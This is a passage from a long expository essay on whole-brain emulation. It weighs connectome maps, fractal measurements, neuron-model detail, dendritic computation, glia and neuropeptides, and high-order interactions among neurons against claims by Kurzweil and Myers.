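In April 2025 the MICrONS consortium, a group of American laboratories, published a map of about a cubic millimetre of one mouse's visual cortex. The mapped tissue contains about 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses. Before preparing the tissue for the electron microscope, the researchers had recorded the activity of about 75,000 of its neurons while the mouse watched videos, so they could compare what many of those neurons responded to with how the neurons were connected.

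Ding and colleagues found that neurons with similar preferences connect more often than neurons with different ones, a rule they call "like-to-like". Proximity alone could explain this, because neighbours often have similar preferences and more chances to touch. To test this, the researchers compared connected neurons with pairs whose fibres ran close to each other but formed no synapse. The rule still held, within and between layers and areas. A neuron's targets also resembled one another more than the pairwise rule alone would predict.

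Schneider-Mizell and colleagues examined 1,352 neurons in a vertical slab of the same tissue. Many inhibitory neurons connected preferentially to particular groups of excitatory neurons, even when those groups were mixed together. Some inhibitory neurons specialised in inhibiting other inhibitory neurons. A model that wired neurons by distance alone would miss both patterns.

These results support the idea that the cortex follows wiring rules, as a small genome requires. But to apply the like-to-like rule, one has to know what each neuron responds to, which depends partly on what the animal has seen. The rule also only makes some connections more likely than others, so nobody can use it to work out the whole list of synapses.

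Another MICrONS study bears on Myers's remark that every pyramidal neuron is as unique as a snowflake. Weis and colleagues compared the branches of more than 30,000 excitatory neurons and found that their shapes mostly vary along a continuum, with a few distinct groups in the deeper layers. So there is some order to the shapes, though they don't fall into a small standard set. A few measurements can place a neuron on the continuum, but they leave out the exact path of each branch, and we can't determine from the map how much those paths matter for what the neuron does. The map also covers only a small part of one animal's brain.

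### What a fractal dimension measures

Measurements can also test Kurzweil's comparison of the brain to a fractal. The standard example of a fractal is the Koch curve. To construct it, you replace the middle third of a straight line with two sides of a triangle, which leaves four pieces, each a third as long as the original line. You then do the same to every piece, and repeat this endlessly. Each quarter of the finished curve is an exact copy of the whole at a third of the size.

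If a shape consists of N copies of itself, each smaller by a factor s, its fractal dimension D is the number for which N = s^D. A straight line consists of three copies at a third of the size, so its dimension is 1. A square consists of nine, so its dimension is 2. For the Koch curve,

D = log 4 / log 3 ≈ 1.26

The curve is more crinkled than a line but does not fill an area.

Researchers usually measure the fractal dimension of a natural object by counting boxes, because natural objects are not made of exact copies. They cover a picture of the object with a grid, count the boxes that contain part of it, and repeat with smaller boxes. If the count grows as (1/ε)^D, where ε is the width of a box, the object behaves like a fractal of dimension D over that range of widths.

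The range of scales matters because almost any irregular object looks fractal over a narrow one. The Koch curve repeats at every scale, however small, but Avnir and colleagues (1998) looked at 96 reports of fractals in physics journals and found that the typical range was only about 1.3 powers of ten. Over that range, the largest boxes are about twenty times as wide as the smallest.

### Neurons, folds and networks

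Dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives most of its input, look like fractals because they fork repeatedly. Smith, Rowland and colleagues (2021) measured them in three-dimensional images of neurons from the rat hippocampus and found a fractal dimension of about 1.4. They called this an "effective" dimension because it held over a limited range of scales, roughly a factor of ten. The range cannot be very large, because a typical dendritic tree is a few hundred micrometres across and its thinnest branches are somewhat less than a micrometre thick. A small branch is also not a miniature neuron, since it has no cell body or axon and cannot do everything the whole cell does.

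The folds of the cortex follow a more striking rule. Mota and Herculano-Houzel (2015) compared the cortex's total area A, including the parts hidden in the folds, with its exposed area E and its thickness T. Across dozens of mammal species, from smooth-brained to heavily folded, they found that

A × √T = k × E^1.25

where k is nearly constant. Suppose that one brain is twice as long as another and has equally thick cortex. Its exposed area is then four times as large, and its total area is 4^1.25 = 2^2.5, or about 5.7, times as large. An ordinary smooth surface would grow by 2², so the folded cortex behaves like a surface of dimension 2.5.

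Wang, Leiberg and colleagues (2024) extended this from differences between brains to scales within one brain. They used a computer to merge the smaller folds step by step in scans of the cortex from eleven primate species, including humans. As the folds disappeared, each brain followed nearly the same rule that relates the different species. They concluded that all these cortices approximate a single fractal shape with a dimension of 2.5. But this applies only to folds. The human cortex is about 2.5 millimetres thick and a hemisphere is less than 200 millimetres long, so the pattern covers less than a hundredfold range of sizes. The layers and cells below that range do not look like small folds.

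Mota and Herculano-Houzel also crumpled sheets of paper of various sizes and thicknesses into balls, which followed the same rule. This suggests that the folds result largely from the physics of a growing sheet, which makes the cortex's shape easy to specify. It also means that we can infer very little from the shape about what the cortex computes.

Networks can be fractal in a different sense, if their modules contain smaller modules. Meunier and colleagues (2009) divided the human brain into about 1,800 regions, connected those whose activity rose and fell together in brain scans, and found a few large modules that split into smaller ones. The visual areas at the back of the brain had fewer subdivisions than areas that combine several senses. Each region contained millions of neurons, so the study could not show whether the nesting continues below that scale.

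Kim and Kaiser measured how widely connections spread between modules. A region of the human brain connected to 12% of the 66 anatomical areas on average, compared with about 31% in randomly rewired networks that were equally modular. A neuron in the worm *C. elegans* connected to 46% of the worm's ten clusters of neurons, compared with 60% after rewiring. So both nervous systems concentrate their connections on fewer areas or clusters than modularity alone would explain. But the two measurements come from different scales in different animals, so they are not evidence that one brain repeats its pattern from regions down to neurons.

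Bassett and colleagues (2010) found nested modules in the human brain, in the worm and in computer chips. In all three, the number of connections leaving a block of the network grew with the block's size according to the same type of rule, which engineers had discovered in chips and called Rent's rule. This similarity in wiring does not imply that the three networks can do the same things.

### Why copies can differ where it matters

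Exact repetition lets a modeller reproduce a structure from its rule, but statistical repetition does not. Someone who knows the rule for the Koch curve can draw every detail of it. The west coast of Britain has a fractal dimension of about 1.25, almost the same as the Koch curve's. That number describes how the coast's length depends on the scale of the map, but not where the bays are, so a sailor still needs a chart to find a harbour. The brain's fractal measurements are also statistical.

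Modules with the same design can also hold different learned settings. If the cerebellum's 15 million Purkinje cells each have 100,000 inputs from granule cells, there are 1.5 trillion connection strengths. At the 4.7 bits per synapse used earlier, recording them would take almost 900 billion bytes, compared with the few tens of thousands that Kurzweil allowed for the design. In many animal experiments, learning a movement changes how Purkinje cells respond, and the strengths of these connections are among the things that change. Replacing the strengths with random values from the same range would leave the module's design intact, but the model would have to learn its movements again.

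### What repetition saves

Repetition still helps a lot. A modeller can write one set of equations for each type of neuron and use it for every neuron of that type. Experimenters can measure a sample of cells and apply the results to the rest, as long as they also measure how much the cells vary. Graphics processors, the chips that run most large neural models, work best when they perform the same operation on many numbers at once, so uniform neurons are faster to simulate than a random assortment.

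But the computer still has to update every neuron's voltage separately. Reducing the arithmetic requires a simpler equation for each neuron or a way to replace many neurons with a few.

If the modules are interchangeable, a program can at least save memory by storing their settings once. Convolutional networks do this by applying one small set of weights at every position in an image to recognise edges and other features. This works because an edge looks the same wherever it appears. A brain can't share weights this way and must grow each copy separately, so a model with general human abilities could be more compact than the brain in this respect. Sharing weights would fail wherever neighbouring modules had learned different things.

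The biggest saving may be in mapping. Zanichelli and colleagues report that reconstructing a neuron and its connections cost roughly $100 in recent projects on larval zebrafish. At that price, mapping all 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace. Mapping a hundred samples of 100,000 neurons each would cost $1 billion. If the brain repeats itself as much as Harris and Shepherd think, well-chosen samples could reveal most of the wiring rules needed to emulate a generic human brain. Emulating a particular person would still require the full map, because the samples would not contain all of that person's connections.

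## Deciding how much of a neuron can be left out

A modeller who knows every type of neuron in the brain still has to choose the equations for each type. The main options are to represent a neuron's firing rate, its voltage at a single point, its voltage in each of many sections of the cell, or the molecules that produce the voltage. Each successive option keeps more of what the real cell does but requires more computing and measurements.

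### The modeller's options

The coarsest common choice is the firing-rate unit. It tracks how many spikes a neuron or a group of neurons produces per second, but not when each spike occurs. A typical equation is

τ dr/dt = −r + f(w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …)

where r is the unit's rate and r₁, r₂ and so on are the rates of its inputs. The weights w set how strongly each input counts, f converts the total input into a rate, and τ sets how quickly the unit responds. One such equation can stand for hundreds of thousands of neurons, and Davison and Appukuttan (2022), in *A faster way to model neuronal circuitry*, point out that an ordinary desktop computer can solve models of this kind. The drawback is that f usually has no deeper justification than fitting the data. According to Heiberg, Kriener and colleagues (2013), in *Firing-rate models for neurons with a broad repertoire of spiking behaviors*, modellers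 can derive it from the behaviour of single neurons only under simplifying assumptions.

A point neuron keeps the individual spikes. The most common version is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which *Neuronify*, a paper on a teaching simulator, describes as having the same voltage throughout its cell body and dendrites. Its equation is

τ dV/dt = −(V − E) + RI

where V is the voltage, E the resting voltage, I the input current and R the membrane's resistance. The term −(V − E) is the leak, which pulls the voltage back towards rest. When V reaches a threshold, the model records a spike, resets V, and ignores its input for a millisecond or two.

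Suppose the resting voltage is −70 millivolts, the threshold is −55, τ is 20 milliseconds, and a steady current makes RI equal to 20 millivolts. In the first millisecond, V rises by 20/20 = 1 millivolt, to −69. The leak now subtracts 1 from the 20, so in the next millisecond V rises by 19/20 = 0.95. The steps keep shrinking, but V crosses the threshold in the twenty-eighth millisecond and the neuron fires. If it then resets to −70 and pauses for 2 milliseconds, it fires about 34 times a second. Doubling the current raises the rate to about 88 times a second, while halving it makes V level off at −60, so the neuron never fires.

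A firing-rate unit can miss the effect of spike timing in the same neuron. If each input spike raises V by 5 millivolts, three simultaneous spikes raise it from −70 to −55, and the neuron fires. Three spikes 20 milliseconds apart raise V only to about −62.5, because most of each increase leaks away before the next spike arrives. A unit that records only the average input rate over a tenth of a second would record the same rate in both cases.

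Modellers can add features to a point neuron with little extra computation. The Izhikevich model, for example, has a second equation for a slow recovery variable. *Overview of Spiking Neural Network Learning Approaches and Their Computational Complexities* reports that this is enough to produce bursts, chattering and several other firing patterns.

A compartmental neuron has a separate voltage and separate ion channels in each piece of the cell. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published the equations that most such models still use. The sodium current in one piece is

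I_Na = g_Na × m³h × (V − E_Na)

where g_Na is the conductance with every sodium channel open, m and h are numbers between 0 and 1 that describe the state of the channels' gates, and E_Na is the voltage at which the sodium current would stop. Other channels have similar terms, and current also flows between neighbouring pieces. Such a model can represent an electrical event confined to one branch, or a drug that blocks one type of channel.

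On Sandberg and Bostrom's figures, this takes about ten thousand times as much computing as a spiking-neuron model. It also requires knowing the amount of every channel in every piece. Deistler, Kadhim and colleagues (2025) made it easier to fit these amounts to recordings by releasing *Jaxley*, a program that adjusts them with the method engineers use to train neural networks. They applied it to models with as many as 100,000 parameters.

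Even a compartmental model leaves out individual molecules. A sodium channel is a protein that snaps open and shut at random. Hodgkin and Huxley could write their equations before anyone had identified the protein, because a patch of membrane usually has so many channels that the random differences average out.

The averaging is inaccurate where there are very few molecules. Most excitatory synapses on a pyramidal cell sit on spines, tiny bumps on the dendrites. A spine with a volume of 0.1 cubic micrometres and a typical resting calcium concentration of 100 nanomolar contains only about six free calcium ions, too few for a smooth concentration to describe well. But a modeller can let the number of ions vary at random with the right probabilities, without calculating the path of each ion.

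### What dendrites compute

The best-supported objection to point neurons concerns NMDA receptors, which are common at excitatory synapses. At rest, magnesium ions block their channels. As the voltage rises, the magnesium leaves and more current flows. Li, Sun and Zang (2026), in *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information*, use a standard formula for the unblocked share:

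unblocked share = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.077V) × [Mg] / 3.57)

Here V is in millivolts and [Mg], the magnesium concentration, is 1 millimolar. The share is 1.6% at −70 millivolts, 14% at −40 and 43% at −20. An NMDA synapse therefore has a larger effect if nearby synapses have already raised the voltage in its part of the dendrite. A point neuron can't reproduce this because its synapses have no locations.

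In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2020; final journal version 2021), Beniaguev, Segev and London measured how much complexity these receptors add. They gave random input to a compartmental model with twelve kinds of ion channel, based on a pyramidal cell from the touch area of a rat's cortex. Then they trained artificial networks of various sizes to predict, for each millisecond, whether the model cell would fire.

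| Neuron to imitate | Network that imitated it well | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | one hidden unit | 0.997 |
| Pyramidal cell without NMDA receptors | one hidden layer of 128 units | 0.991 |
| Pyramidal cell with NMDA receptors | seven layers of 128 units | 0.991 |

The score is the probability that the network gives a higher rating to a random millisecond with a spike than to one without, so guessing would score 0.5. Because spikes are rare, a network can score close to 1 and still predict many false ones. If a cell fires once a second, a network that wrongly predicts a spike in 0.2% of the silent milliseconds predicts about two false spikes for every real one, although some of these may be real spikes predicted slightly too early or too late.

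Seven layers may also be more than necessary. Beniaguev and colleagues call their result an upper bound because training can miss a smaller network that would work. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* notes that their accuracy was already close to its maximum with four layers. According to *Dendrites and Efficiency*, Poirazi and Mel needed only two layers in 2003, but they predicted a neuron's average firing rate rather than the timing of its spikes. Human neurons seem harder to imitate than rat neurons. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* compares one cell of each kind from the upper layers of the cortex and reports lower scores for the human cell at every network depth.

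These results are good evidence that one point neuron can't replace one pyramidal cell, but they don't support simulating molecules, because the compartmental model contained none and represented NMDA receptors with a formula. The trained network was also several orders of magnitude faster than the compartmental model. Oláh, Pedersen and Rowan took a similar approach in *Ultrafast simulation of large-scale neocortical microcircuitry with biophysically realistic neurons* (2022), and their networks reproduced the way NMDA receptors amplify inputs that arrive close together. Such networks could greatly reduce the computation needed for large models of the cortex. But they simulate neurons rather than emulate them, because they predict the voltage at the cell body without reproducing what happens in the branches.

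Human dendrites may have another ability that point neurons lack. In *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons*, Gidon and colleagues (2020) recorded from slices of cortex removed from patients during surgery and found dendritic calcium spikes that were largest when the input just reached the threshold and shrank when it was stronger. This could let a dendrite compute exclusive-or, the XOR of Rule 30, by responding to either of two inputs alone but not to both. A point neuron can't do this, because if each input alone takes it past its threshold, both together take it further past.

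Gidon and colleagues recorded the calcium spikes in real cells but demonstrated the exclusive-or in a compartmental model. Matthew Larkum, one of the researchers, cautioned in a news item from ECN Berlin that almost nothing was known about such dendrites in other species, or about how they work when the whole brain is active. Fişek and Häusser (2020) point out in *Are Human Dendrites Different?* that the recordings were among the first from human cortical dendrites.

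Li and colleagues tested whether the effect survives more realistic input. In models of three human neurons with different shapes, it appeared when the synapses, either bunched together or spread out, fired at random times. It disappeared when all the synapses fired at once. But the models used a formula from the 2020 study that weakens the calcium current by 63% for every 11.7 millivolts the dendrite is above the threshold. Much of the suppression that produces exclusive-or was therefore built into the models, and the results can't show that living brains use exclusive-or.

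A few point neurons connected in two layers can also compute exclusive-or, so a model with general human abilities might not need dendrites that do so. But a model that copies a connectome with one point neuron per cell would lose this computation wherever the real brain relies on dendrites to perform it.

### How well point neurons match recordings

*Generalized leaky integrate-and-fire models classify multiple neuron types* (Teeter, Iyer and colleagues, 2018) fitted point-neuron models to 645 cells in slices of mouse visual cortex. The models were fitted to each cell's response to a fluctuating injected current and tested on a new current. The plain leaky integrate-and-fire model explained 70% of the variation in spike times at a resolution of 10 milliseconds. The most elaborate version, which included currents that follow each spike and a threshold that depends on recent activity, explained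 78%, but only 253 of the cells had the data needed to fit it. Extra detail did not always help, since a version that added only more realistic rules for resetting after a spike explained 68%.

This is a good result for such simple models, but the test favoured them. Teeter and colleagues injected the current at the cell body, which bypasses the dendrites, and they acknowledge that this makes it especially reasonable to treat the cell as a single compartment. Their findings are compatible with those of Beniaguev and colleagues, whose input came through thousands of synapses, because a point neuron can model well how a cell turns current into spikes without modelling well how the cell's synapses produce that current.

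A network of simulated neurons might still behave normally if each neuron is slightly inaccurate. Researchers can test this by building the same network with compartmental neurons and with point neurons. Billeh, Cai and colleagues did this for the mouse's primary visual cortex in *Systematic Integration of Structural and Functional Data into Multi-Scale Models* (2020). Their model has about 230,000 neurons in 17 classes. According to the Allen Institute's *About the model*, every neuron in one version has a counterpart in the other with the same position, inputs and targets. In the detailed version, compartmental neurons fill a central core with a radius of 400 micrometres, and point neurons surround them.

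Billeh and colleagues gave both versions simulated signals from the eye and compared the results with recordings from awake mice. The two versions produced similar distributions of firing rates. The researchers claimed only this similarity, and only for the questions they had investigated. They did not show that a given neuron fires at the same moments in both versions.

The versions differ in whether they can reproduce voltages outside the cells. Currents that enter a neuron in one place and leave it in another create small voltages in the surrounding tissue, which electrodes pick up. A point neuron has no spatial extent, so it can't generate this signal without an additional model. Using the detailed version, Rimehaug and colleagues (2023) found that moving synapses to different parts of the dendrites changed the signal substantially but had little effect on firing rates. Someone who cares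 only about spikes can take this as a reason to leave the dendrites out.

But the dendrites in the detailed version were passive, and that is the omission that matters most here. The neurons had voltage-dependent channels at the cell body, but they could not produce the calcium spikes that Gidon and colleagues found in dendrites. The comparison shows that a neuron's shape can matter little when its branches only conduct current. A stronger test would give the dendrites NMDA receptors and calcium channels, then have both versions perform a task that depends on them.

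### Signals that a wiring diagram misses

Neurons can also signal to cells they aren't connected to by releasing neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that can drift past the synapse and affect any cell with the right receptor. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) activated neurons in the worm *C. elegans* one at a time with light and recorded the responses of the others, covering 23,433 pairs in the worm's head. The responses differed from what a model based on the wiring predicted. Signalling outside the synapses was part of the reason, since some responses disappeared in mutant worms that can't release neuropeptides normally. Several of these signals took effect in less than a second, even between neurons with no direct connection.

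This is a serious problem for anyone who expects a connectome to be enough, but it can be addressed fairly simply. Also in 2023, Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues drew up a second map of the worm, based on which neurons make each peptide, which neurons make a receptor for it, and which receptors it activates in laboratory tests. The map shows which neurons could communicate through peptides, but not how strongly. A modeller can add these links to a network of point neurons as slow connections, without tracking any peptide molecules.

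Glial cells can affect behaviour too. Mu and colleagues (2019) put larval zebrafish in a virtual environment where swimming no longer moved the scenery. The fish first tried harder and then gave up for a while. Neurons that release norepinephrine signalled each failure, and calcium built up in nearby glial cells until it triggered the passive state. When the researchers disabled the glia, the fish kept trying, and when they activated the glia, the fish stopped swimming. Chen, Duque and colleagues (2025) found that the glia release ATP, which turns into adenosine outside the cells, and that the adenosine suppresses swimming.

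A model without glia would presumably never give up, however accurate its neurons were. Yet the missing part resembles the leaky equation for a point neuron, with failures as the input, a time constant of seconds, and a threshold for giving up. The hard part was discovering that glia do this, which a map of neurons and synapses could not have revealed. Zanichelli and colleagues report that experimenters can so far track neuromodulators and neuropeptides only sparsely.

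### Many settings, one rhythm

Research on crabs and lobsters shows that the exact values don't matter to some extent, which makes the need to measure so much less of a problem. A small cluster of neurons controls the animals' stomach muscles and produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of neurons fire in a fixed order about once a second.

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, built a simplified version of the circuit with three model neurons and seven synapses. They used five or six variants of each neuron, which differed in their ion channels, and five or six strengths for each synapse, and simulated all 20,250,000 combinations. About a fifth produced roughly the right rhythm, and 452,516 also had timing within the range that the researchers had measured in real lobsters. Some of these circuits had very different channels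 and synapses from one another. This is called degeneracy, meaning that different arrangements of parts do the same job.

Real animals vary in a similar way. Schulz, Goaillard and Marder (2006) found that the strength of a particular channel in the same identified neuron can differ two- to fourfold between crabs with normal rhythms. So a modeller who wants a working circuit need not copy the exact amount of each protein in any one crab.

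But only 2.2% of the combinations worked. If a brain needed ten such circuits and someone drew the settings for each at random from these ranges, all ten would work about once in 3 × 10^16 attempts. This weakens Kurzweil's suggestion that random variation within set limits can fill in the details, because the values have to fit together. A real animal adjusts them as it grows, and a modeller would have to do the same by training the model.

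A model built from average values can also behave wrongly. Suppose a neuron behaves correctly whenever the strengths of two of its channels multiply to 4. Strengths of 1 and 4 work, and so do 4 and 1, but the averages, 2.5 and 2.5, multiply to 6.25. Golowasch and colleagues (2002) found this problem in a realistic neuron model, where averaging several successful sets of values gave a neuron that behaved differently from all of them. One therefore needs to know which amounts of the channels occur together in a type of cell, as well as the typical amount of each.

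Circuits that look alike can also respond differently when conditions change. Tang and colleagues (2010) warmed the crab's circuit from 7 to 23°C and reported that the rhythm sped up about fourfold but kept the same relative timing. When they went beyond that range in 2012, the timing varied from one crab to another, and the rhythm eventually broke down. Drugs can reveal similar differences. Grashow and colleagues (2009) made pairs of crab neurons inhibit each other through artificial synapses and then applied serotonin, which had a consistent effect on average but an unusual one on some pairs.

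A coarse model can therefore match a circuit perfectly in normal conditions and fail in others. Human brains have to cope with fever, caffeine, alcohol and constant changes in their own neuromodulators, even though they don't warm up by 16 degrees.

More recordings can narrow down the possibilities. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, gave two artificial networks the same wiring but different settings for the individual neurons, and trained one to imitate the other. When the trained network matched only the other's performance on a task, its internal activity was often still wrong. Training it to match the activity of a small subset of the other's neurons was often enough to get the rest right. This is encouraging for coarse models, though the networks were made of simple units, unlike the brain that a model would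 have to imitate.

### Measuring molecules without simulating them

Someone who says that molecules matter may mean that a computer has to simulate them, or that experimenters have to measure them to set the parameters of a simpler model. The evidence for more detail mostly supports the second claim.

| Missing detail | What someone has to measure | What the model can contain |
|---|---|---|
| NMDA receptors | how many there are at each synapse | the formula for magnesium block |
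| Dendritic calcium spikes | calcium channels along the branches, and responses to weak and strong input | an extra current in some compartments |
| Neuropeptides | which cells make each peptide and its receptors | slow connections outside the synapses |
| Glia | what activates them and what they release | a slow unit for each group of cells |
| Differences between individual neurons | the amounts of each channel that occur together | different parameters for each neuron |

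Storing ten one-byte measurements for each of 10^14 synapses would take a petabyte of memory. Storing the state of every molecule would take about 300 billion times as much, based on Sandberg and Bostrom's figures.

But these measurements are hard to get. Zanichelli and colleagues explain that electron microscopy, the usual method for mapping connections, shows very little about which neurotransmitters, receptors and ion channels are present. One alternative is expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue so that an ordinary light microscope can resolve synapses. It also preserves labels attached to particular molecules.

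Another approach is to infer a neuron's electrical properties from its active genes. *Single-neuron models linking electrophysiology, morphology, and transcriptomics across cortical cell types* (2022) describes 9,200 compartmental models based on recordings from 230 mouse neurons. Differences in gene activity between cell types corresponded to differences in the amounts of certain channels in their models. *From point neurons to biophysically detailed networks* (Herrera, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ongoing work to fit point neurons to mouse and human cells, using a technique called Patch-seq that measures shape, electrical behaviour and gene activity in the same cell. If gene activity proves to be a reliable guide to electrical properties, molecular labels on a scanned brain could supply the parameters even for a model that represents each neuron as a point.

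This also settles part of the argument between Myers and Kurzweil. Myers was right that a modeller has to know a great deal about proteins, but Kurzweil may still be right that the finished model need not contain them. However, the finished model would be more complicated than the one Kurzweil described, which replaced whole clusters of neurons with simple algorithms. None of the experiments here shows that that simplification works.

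Learning is the most likely exception, because its chemistry changes the numbers that a coarse model treats as fixed. A model that has to learn like the original needs a rule for those changes. Zanichelli and colleagues consider it an open question which details are necessary, and they recommend collecting molecular, structural and activity data from the same small animals to answer it. Researchers could also simulate a few synapses in full chemical detail and look for a short rule that gives the same changes in strength, much as Beniaguev and colleagues replaced a detailed neuron model with a faster one. If no such rule exists for some kind of synapse, the brain model would have to include that synapse's chemistry.

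## Measuring interactions among many neurons at once

Critics of the small-genome argument say that intelligence arises from complex interactions in the working brain, as well as during its development. One testable prediction of this view is that the activity of larger groups of neurons would be predicted badly from how often each neuron fires and how often each pair fires together. A dependence among three or more parts that cannot be inferred from the pairs is called a high-order interaction.

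### Three coins

Suppose you toss two fair coins, then place a third so that it shows heads if the first two differ and tails if they match. This is exclusive-or again. Any two of the coins look independent, because all four combinations are equally likely, yet any two determine the third. Three independent coins would have eight equally likely combinations, or 3 bits. These have only four, or 2 bits, and the one-bit difference measures a dependence among all three coins that doesn't appear in any pair.

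The rule can be imperfect. Dehghani (2026), in *How Long Is the Coast of a Neuron?*, works through a noisier version, equivalent to the third coin breaking the rule in 2.7% of tosses. In that version, 0.82 bits remain.

### How far pairs go

Ten neurons that each either fire or stay silent in a short time window have 1,024 possible joint patterns, and a hundred neurons have more than 10^30. Since no recording is long enough to sample that many, researchers ask what the pairs alone would predict. They look for the most random distribution of patterns, the one with the highest entropy, that still has the observed firing rates and pair correlations. This pairwise maximum-entropy model gives each pattern the probability

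P(σ₁, σ₂, …, σ_N) = (1/Z) × exp(Σ hᵢσᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ)

Here σᵢ is +1 if neuron i fires in the window and −1 if it does not, hᵢ sets how readily it fires, and Jᵢⱼ sets how strongly neurons i and j tend to do the same thing. The second sum covers every pair once, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A computer adjusts h and J until the model's firing rates and correlations match the measured ones. For ten neurons, it has to fit 55 numbers, 10 values of h and 45 of J.

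To score the model, let S₁ be the entropy if the neurons were independent, S₂ the entropy of the pairwise model and S the entropy of the real patterns. The share of the correlation that pairs account for is

(S₁ − S₂) / (S₁ − S)

For the three coins, every h and J is zero, so S₁ and S₂ are both 3 bits and the score is 0.

In *Weak pairwise correlations imply strongly correlated network states in a neural population*, Schneidman, Berry and colleagues (2006) applied this to the salamander retina. They recorded 40 ganglion cells, which send the eye's output to the brain, while showing the retina films of natural scenes. Although most pairs were only weakly correlated, ten of the cells fired within the same 20 milliseconds several times a minute. A model that treated the cells as independent would predict this once every three weeks. The pairwise model corrected this error and accounted for about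 90% of the correlation in groups of ten cells. It did about as well in guinea pig retina and in cortical neurons grown in a dish.

*Pairwise Maximum Entropy Models for Studying Large Biological Systems* (Roudi, Nirenberg and Latham, 2009) showed that a pairwise model will fit small groups of neurons well almost regardless of how the neurons interact. When spikes are rare, two neurons seldom fire in the same time window and three hardly ever do, so triplets have little effect on the score. The model will do well whenever the number of neurons times the chance of a spike per window is far below 1. For neurons that fire once a second, with 20-millisecond windows, the product reaches 1 at 50 neurons. A good fit to ten such cells is therefore almost no evidence that the model would work for a whole retina or a brain.

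### Larger groups and closer neighbours

Ganmor, Segev and Schneidman (2011), in *Sparse low-order interaction network underlies a highly correlated and learnable neural population*, recorded 99 ganglion cells. The pairwise model still fitted well when they showed the retina random flicker, but with natural films it predicted the most common patterns poorly. Natural scenes have high-order structure of their own, so the researchers tested whether this explained the failure. They shuffled each cell's responses among repeats of the same film, which preserves only the correlations that the film causes. Most of the high-order interactions disappeared, so the retina's circuitry must help to produce them.

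Ohiorhenuan, Mechler and colleagues (2010), in *Sparse coding and high-order correlations in fine-scale cortical networks*, recorded from the primary visual cortex of anaesthetised macaques. Pairwise interactions were enough to predict the joint firing of neurons more than about half a millimetre apart, but often not of neurons within 0.3 millimetres of each other. The high-order interactions among nearby neurons changed quickly with what the animal was shown, and slightly reduced the information that a cluster carried about the image. High-order interactions therefore don't necessarily indicate more powerful computation.

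*The quality and complexity of pairwise maximum entropy models* (Olsen, Whitlock and Roudi, 2024) tested groups of up to 100 neurons in the cortex of rats looking for food. The pairwise score was close to 1 for the smallest groups, had dropped to about 0.6 in some groups of 20, and levelled off near 0.2 at about 40 neurons. The last figure is probably too low, because underestimating the real entropy lowers the score. The recording had about 450,000 time windows, and an entropy estimated from the frequency of each pattern cannot exceed log₂ 450,000, or 18.8 bits. The estimate stopped growing at around 40 neurons, although each additional neuron should add some randomness of its own. Olsen and colleagues concluded from their checks that the limited data did not substantially affect the results, but the decline up to 20 neurons is better established than the plateau.

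Researchers still disagree about whether pairwise models are adequate for groups of around a hundred neurons. *Neural subspaces, minimax entropy, and mean-field theory for networks of neurons* (2025) describes them as extremely successful at that size, whereas Hegade (2026), in *Higher-order interactions renormalize the thermodynamic signature of neural population codes*, considers interactions beyond pairs necessary for the retina. They disagree partly about what to measure. Olsen and colleagues found that a pairwise model can predict how often three neurons fire together quite well and still score poorly on the full set of patterns. *Bistability, non-ergodicity, and inhibition in pairwise maximum-entropy models* reports that pairwise models fitted to cortical data can also fail above a certain group size, predicting long periods in which up to 90% of the neurons are active at once, which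 nobody observes.

So high-order interactions are real, but there may be few of them. A hundred neurons have 161,700 possible triplets and almost four million possible groups of four. Yet Ganmor and colleagues needed only 450 parameters to outperform the pairwise model, which has almost 5,000 for 99 cells. They kept only the interactions that they could identify from frequent patterns. Beyond pairs, these were mostly triplets, with some groups of four and a single group of five. Ramirez and Bialek (2021), in *Compression as a path to simplification*, reached a similar conclusion by another method. Their interactions were not pairwise, but the number of parameters still grew only with the square of the number of neurons. *Dynamical and Coupling Structure of Pulse-Coupled Networks in Maximum Entropy Analysis* offers a partial explanation from simulated networks, where sparse wiring makes many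 of the possible high-order terms vanish. These results are mildly encouraging for anyone hoping to describe the brain compactly.

### Synergy and redundancy

Another line of research concerns the information two sources provide about a target. Two thermometers in the same room provide mostly redundant information about its temperature, because either one is enough. Synergy is information available only from both sources together. In the three-coin example, the first two coins carry one bit of synergy about the third and no redundancy.

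Most real cases mix the two, and there is no agreed way to separate them. *A Generative Model for Higher-Order Network Dynamics* (2026) uses a common definition of synergy: the information two sources provide together beyond what the more informative one provides alone. Suppose a neuron fires only if both of its inputs arrive, and each input independently arrives half the time. Either input alone gives 0.31 bits of information about whether the neuron fires, and both together give 0.81, so the synergy is 0.5 bits.

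Any point neuron with a suitable threshold can do this. The pairwise maximum-entropy model also reproduces it exactly, because it is clear from the pairwise statistics that the neuron never fires when either input is silent and that it fires as often as the two inputs fire together. So a circuit can have plenty of synergy without any high-order interaction in the sense used for the retina. "Higher-order" effects reported in papers may be either synergy or interactions in that sense.

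### What brain scans add

Most studies of synergy in humans use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen. Three widely cited ones analysed scans from the Human Connectome Project, a large public collection.

Luppi and colleagues (2022) used scans of 100 people at rest and divided the brain into 232 regions. For each pair of regions, they estimated how much information the pair's present activity carried about its future activity, and whether that information was redundant or synergistic. Redundancy was highest in areas that handle the senses and movement, and synergy was highest in frontal and parietal areas that combine information from many sources. Synergy also made up a larger share of the total in humans than in macaques. This comparison is the most direct attempt to link synergy to intelligence, but the two species differ in many other ways,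 and their scans also differed.

Varley and colleagues (2023) looked for larger synergistic groups among 200 regions of the cortex. The most synergistic groups typically had about ten regions from several known brain networks, and they did not appear in ordinary maps of pairwise correlations. Santoro and colleagues (2024) identified moments when three regions were active together more strongly than expected from their pairwise activity. Measures based on these moments worked better than pairwise measures for identifying which task a person was doing and for matching scans to individuals. The advantage came from local measures, and whole-brain summaries did no better than pairwise ones.

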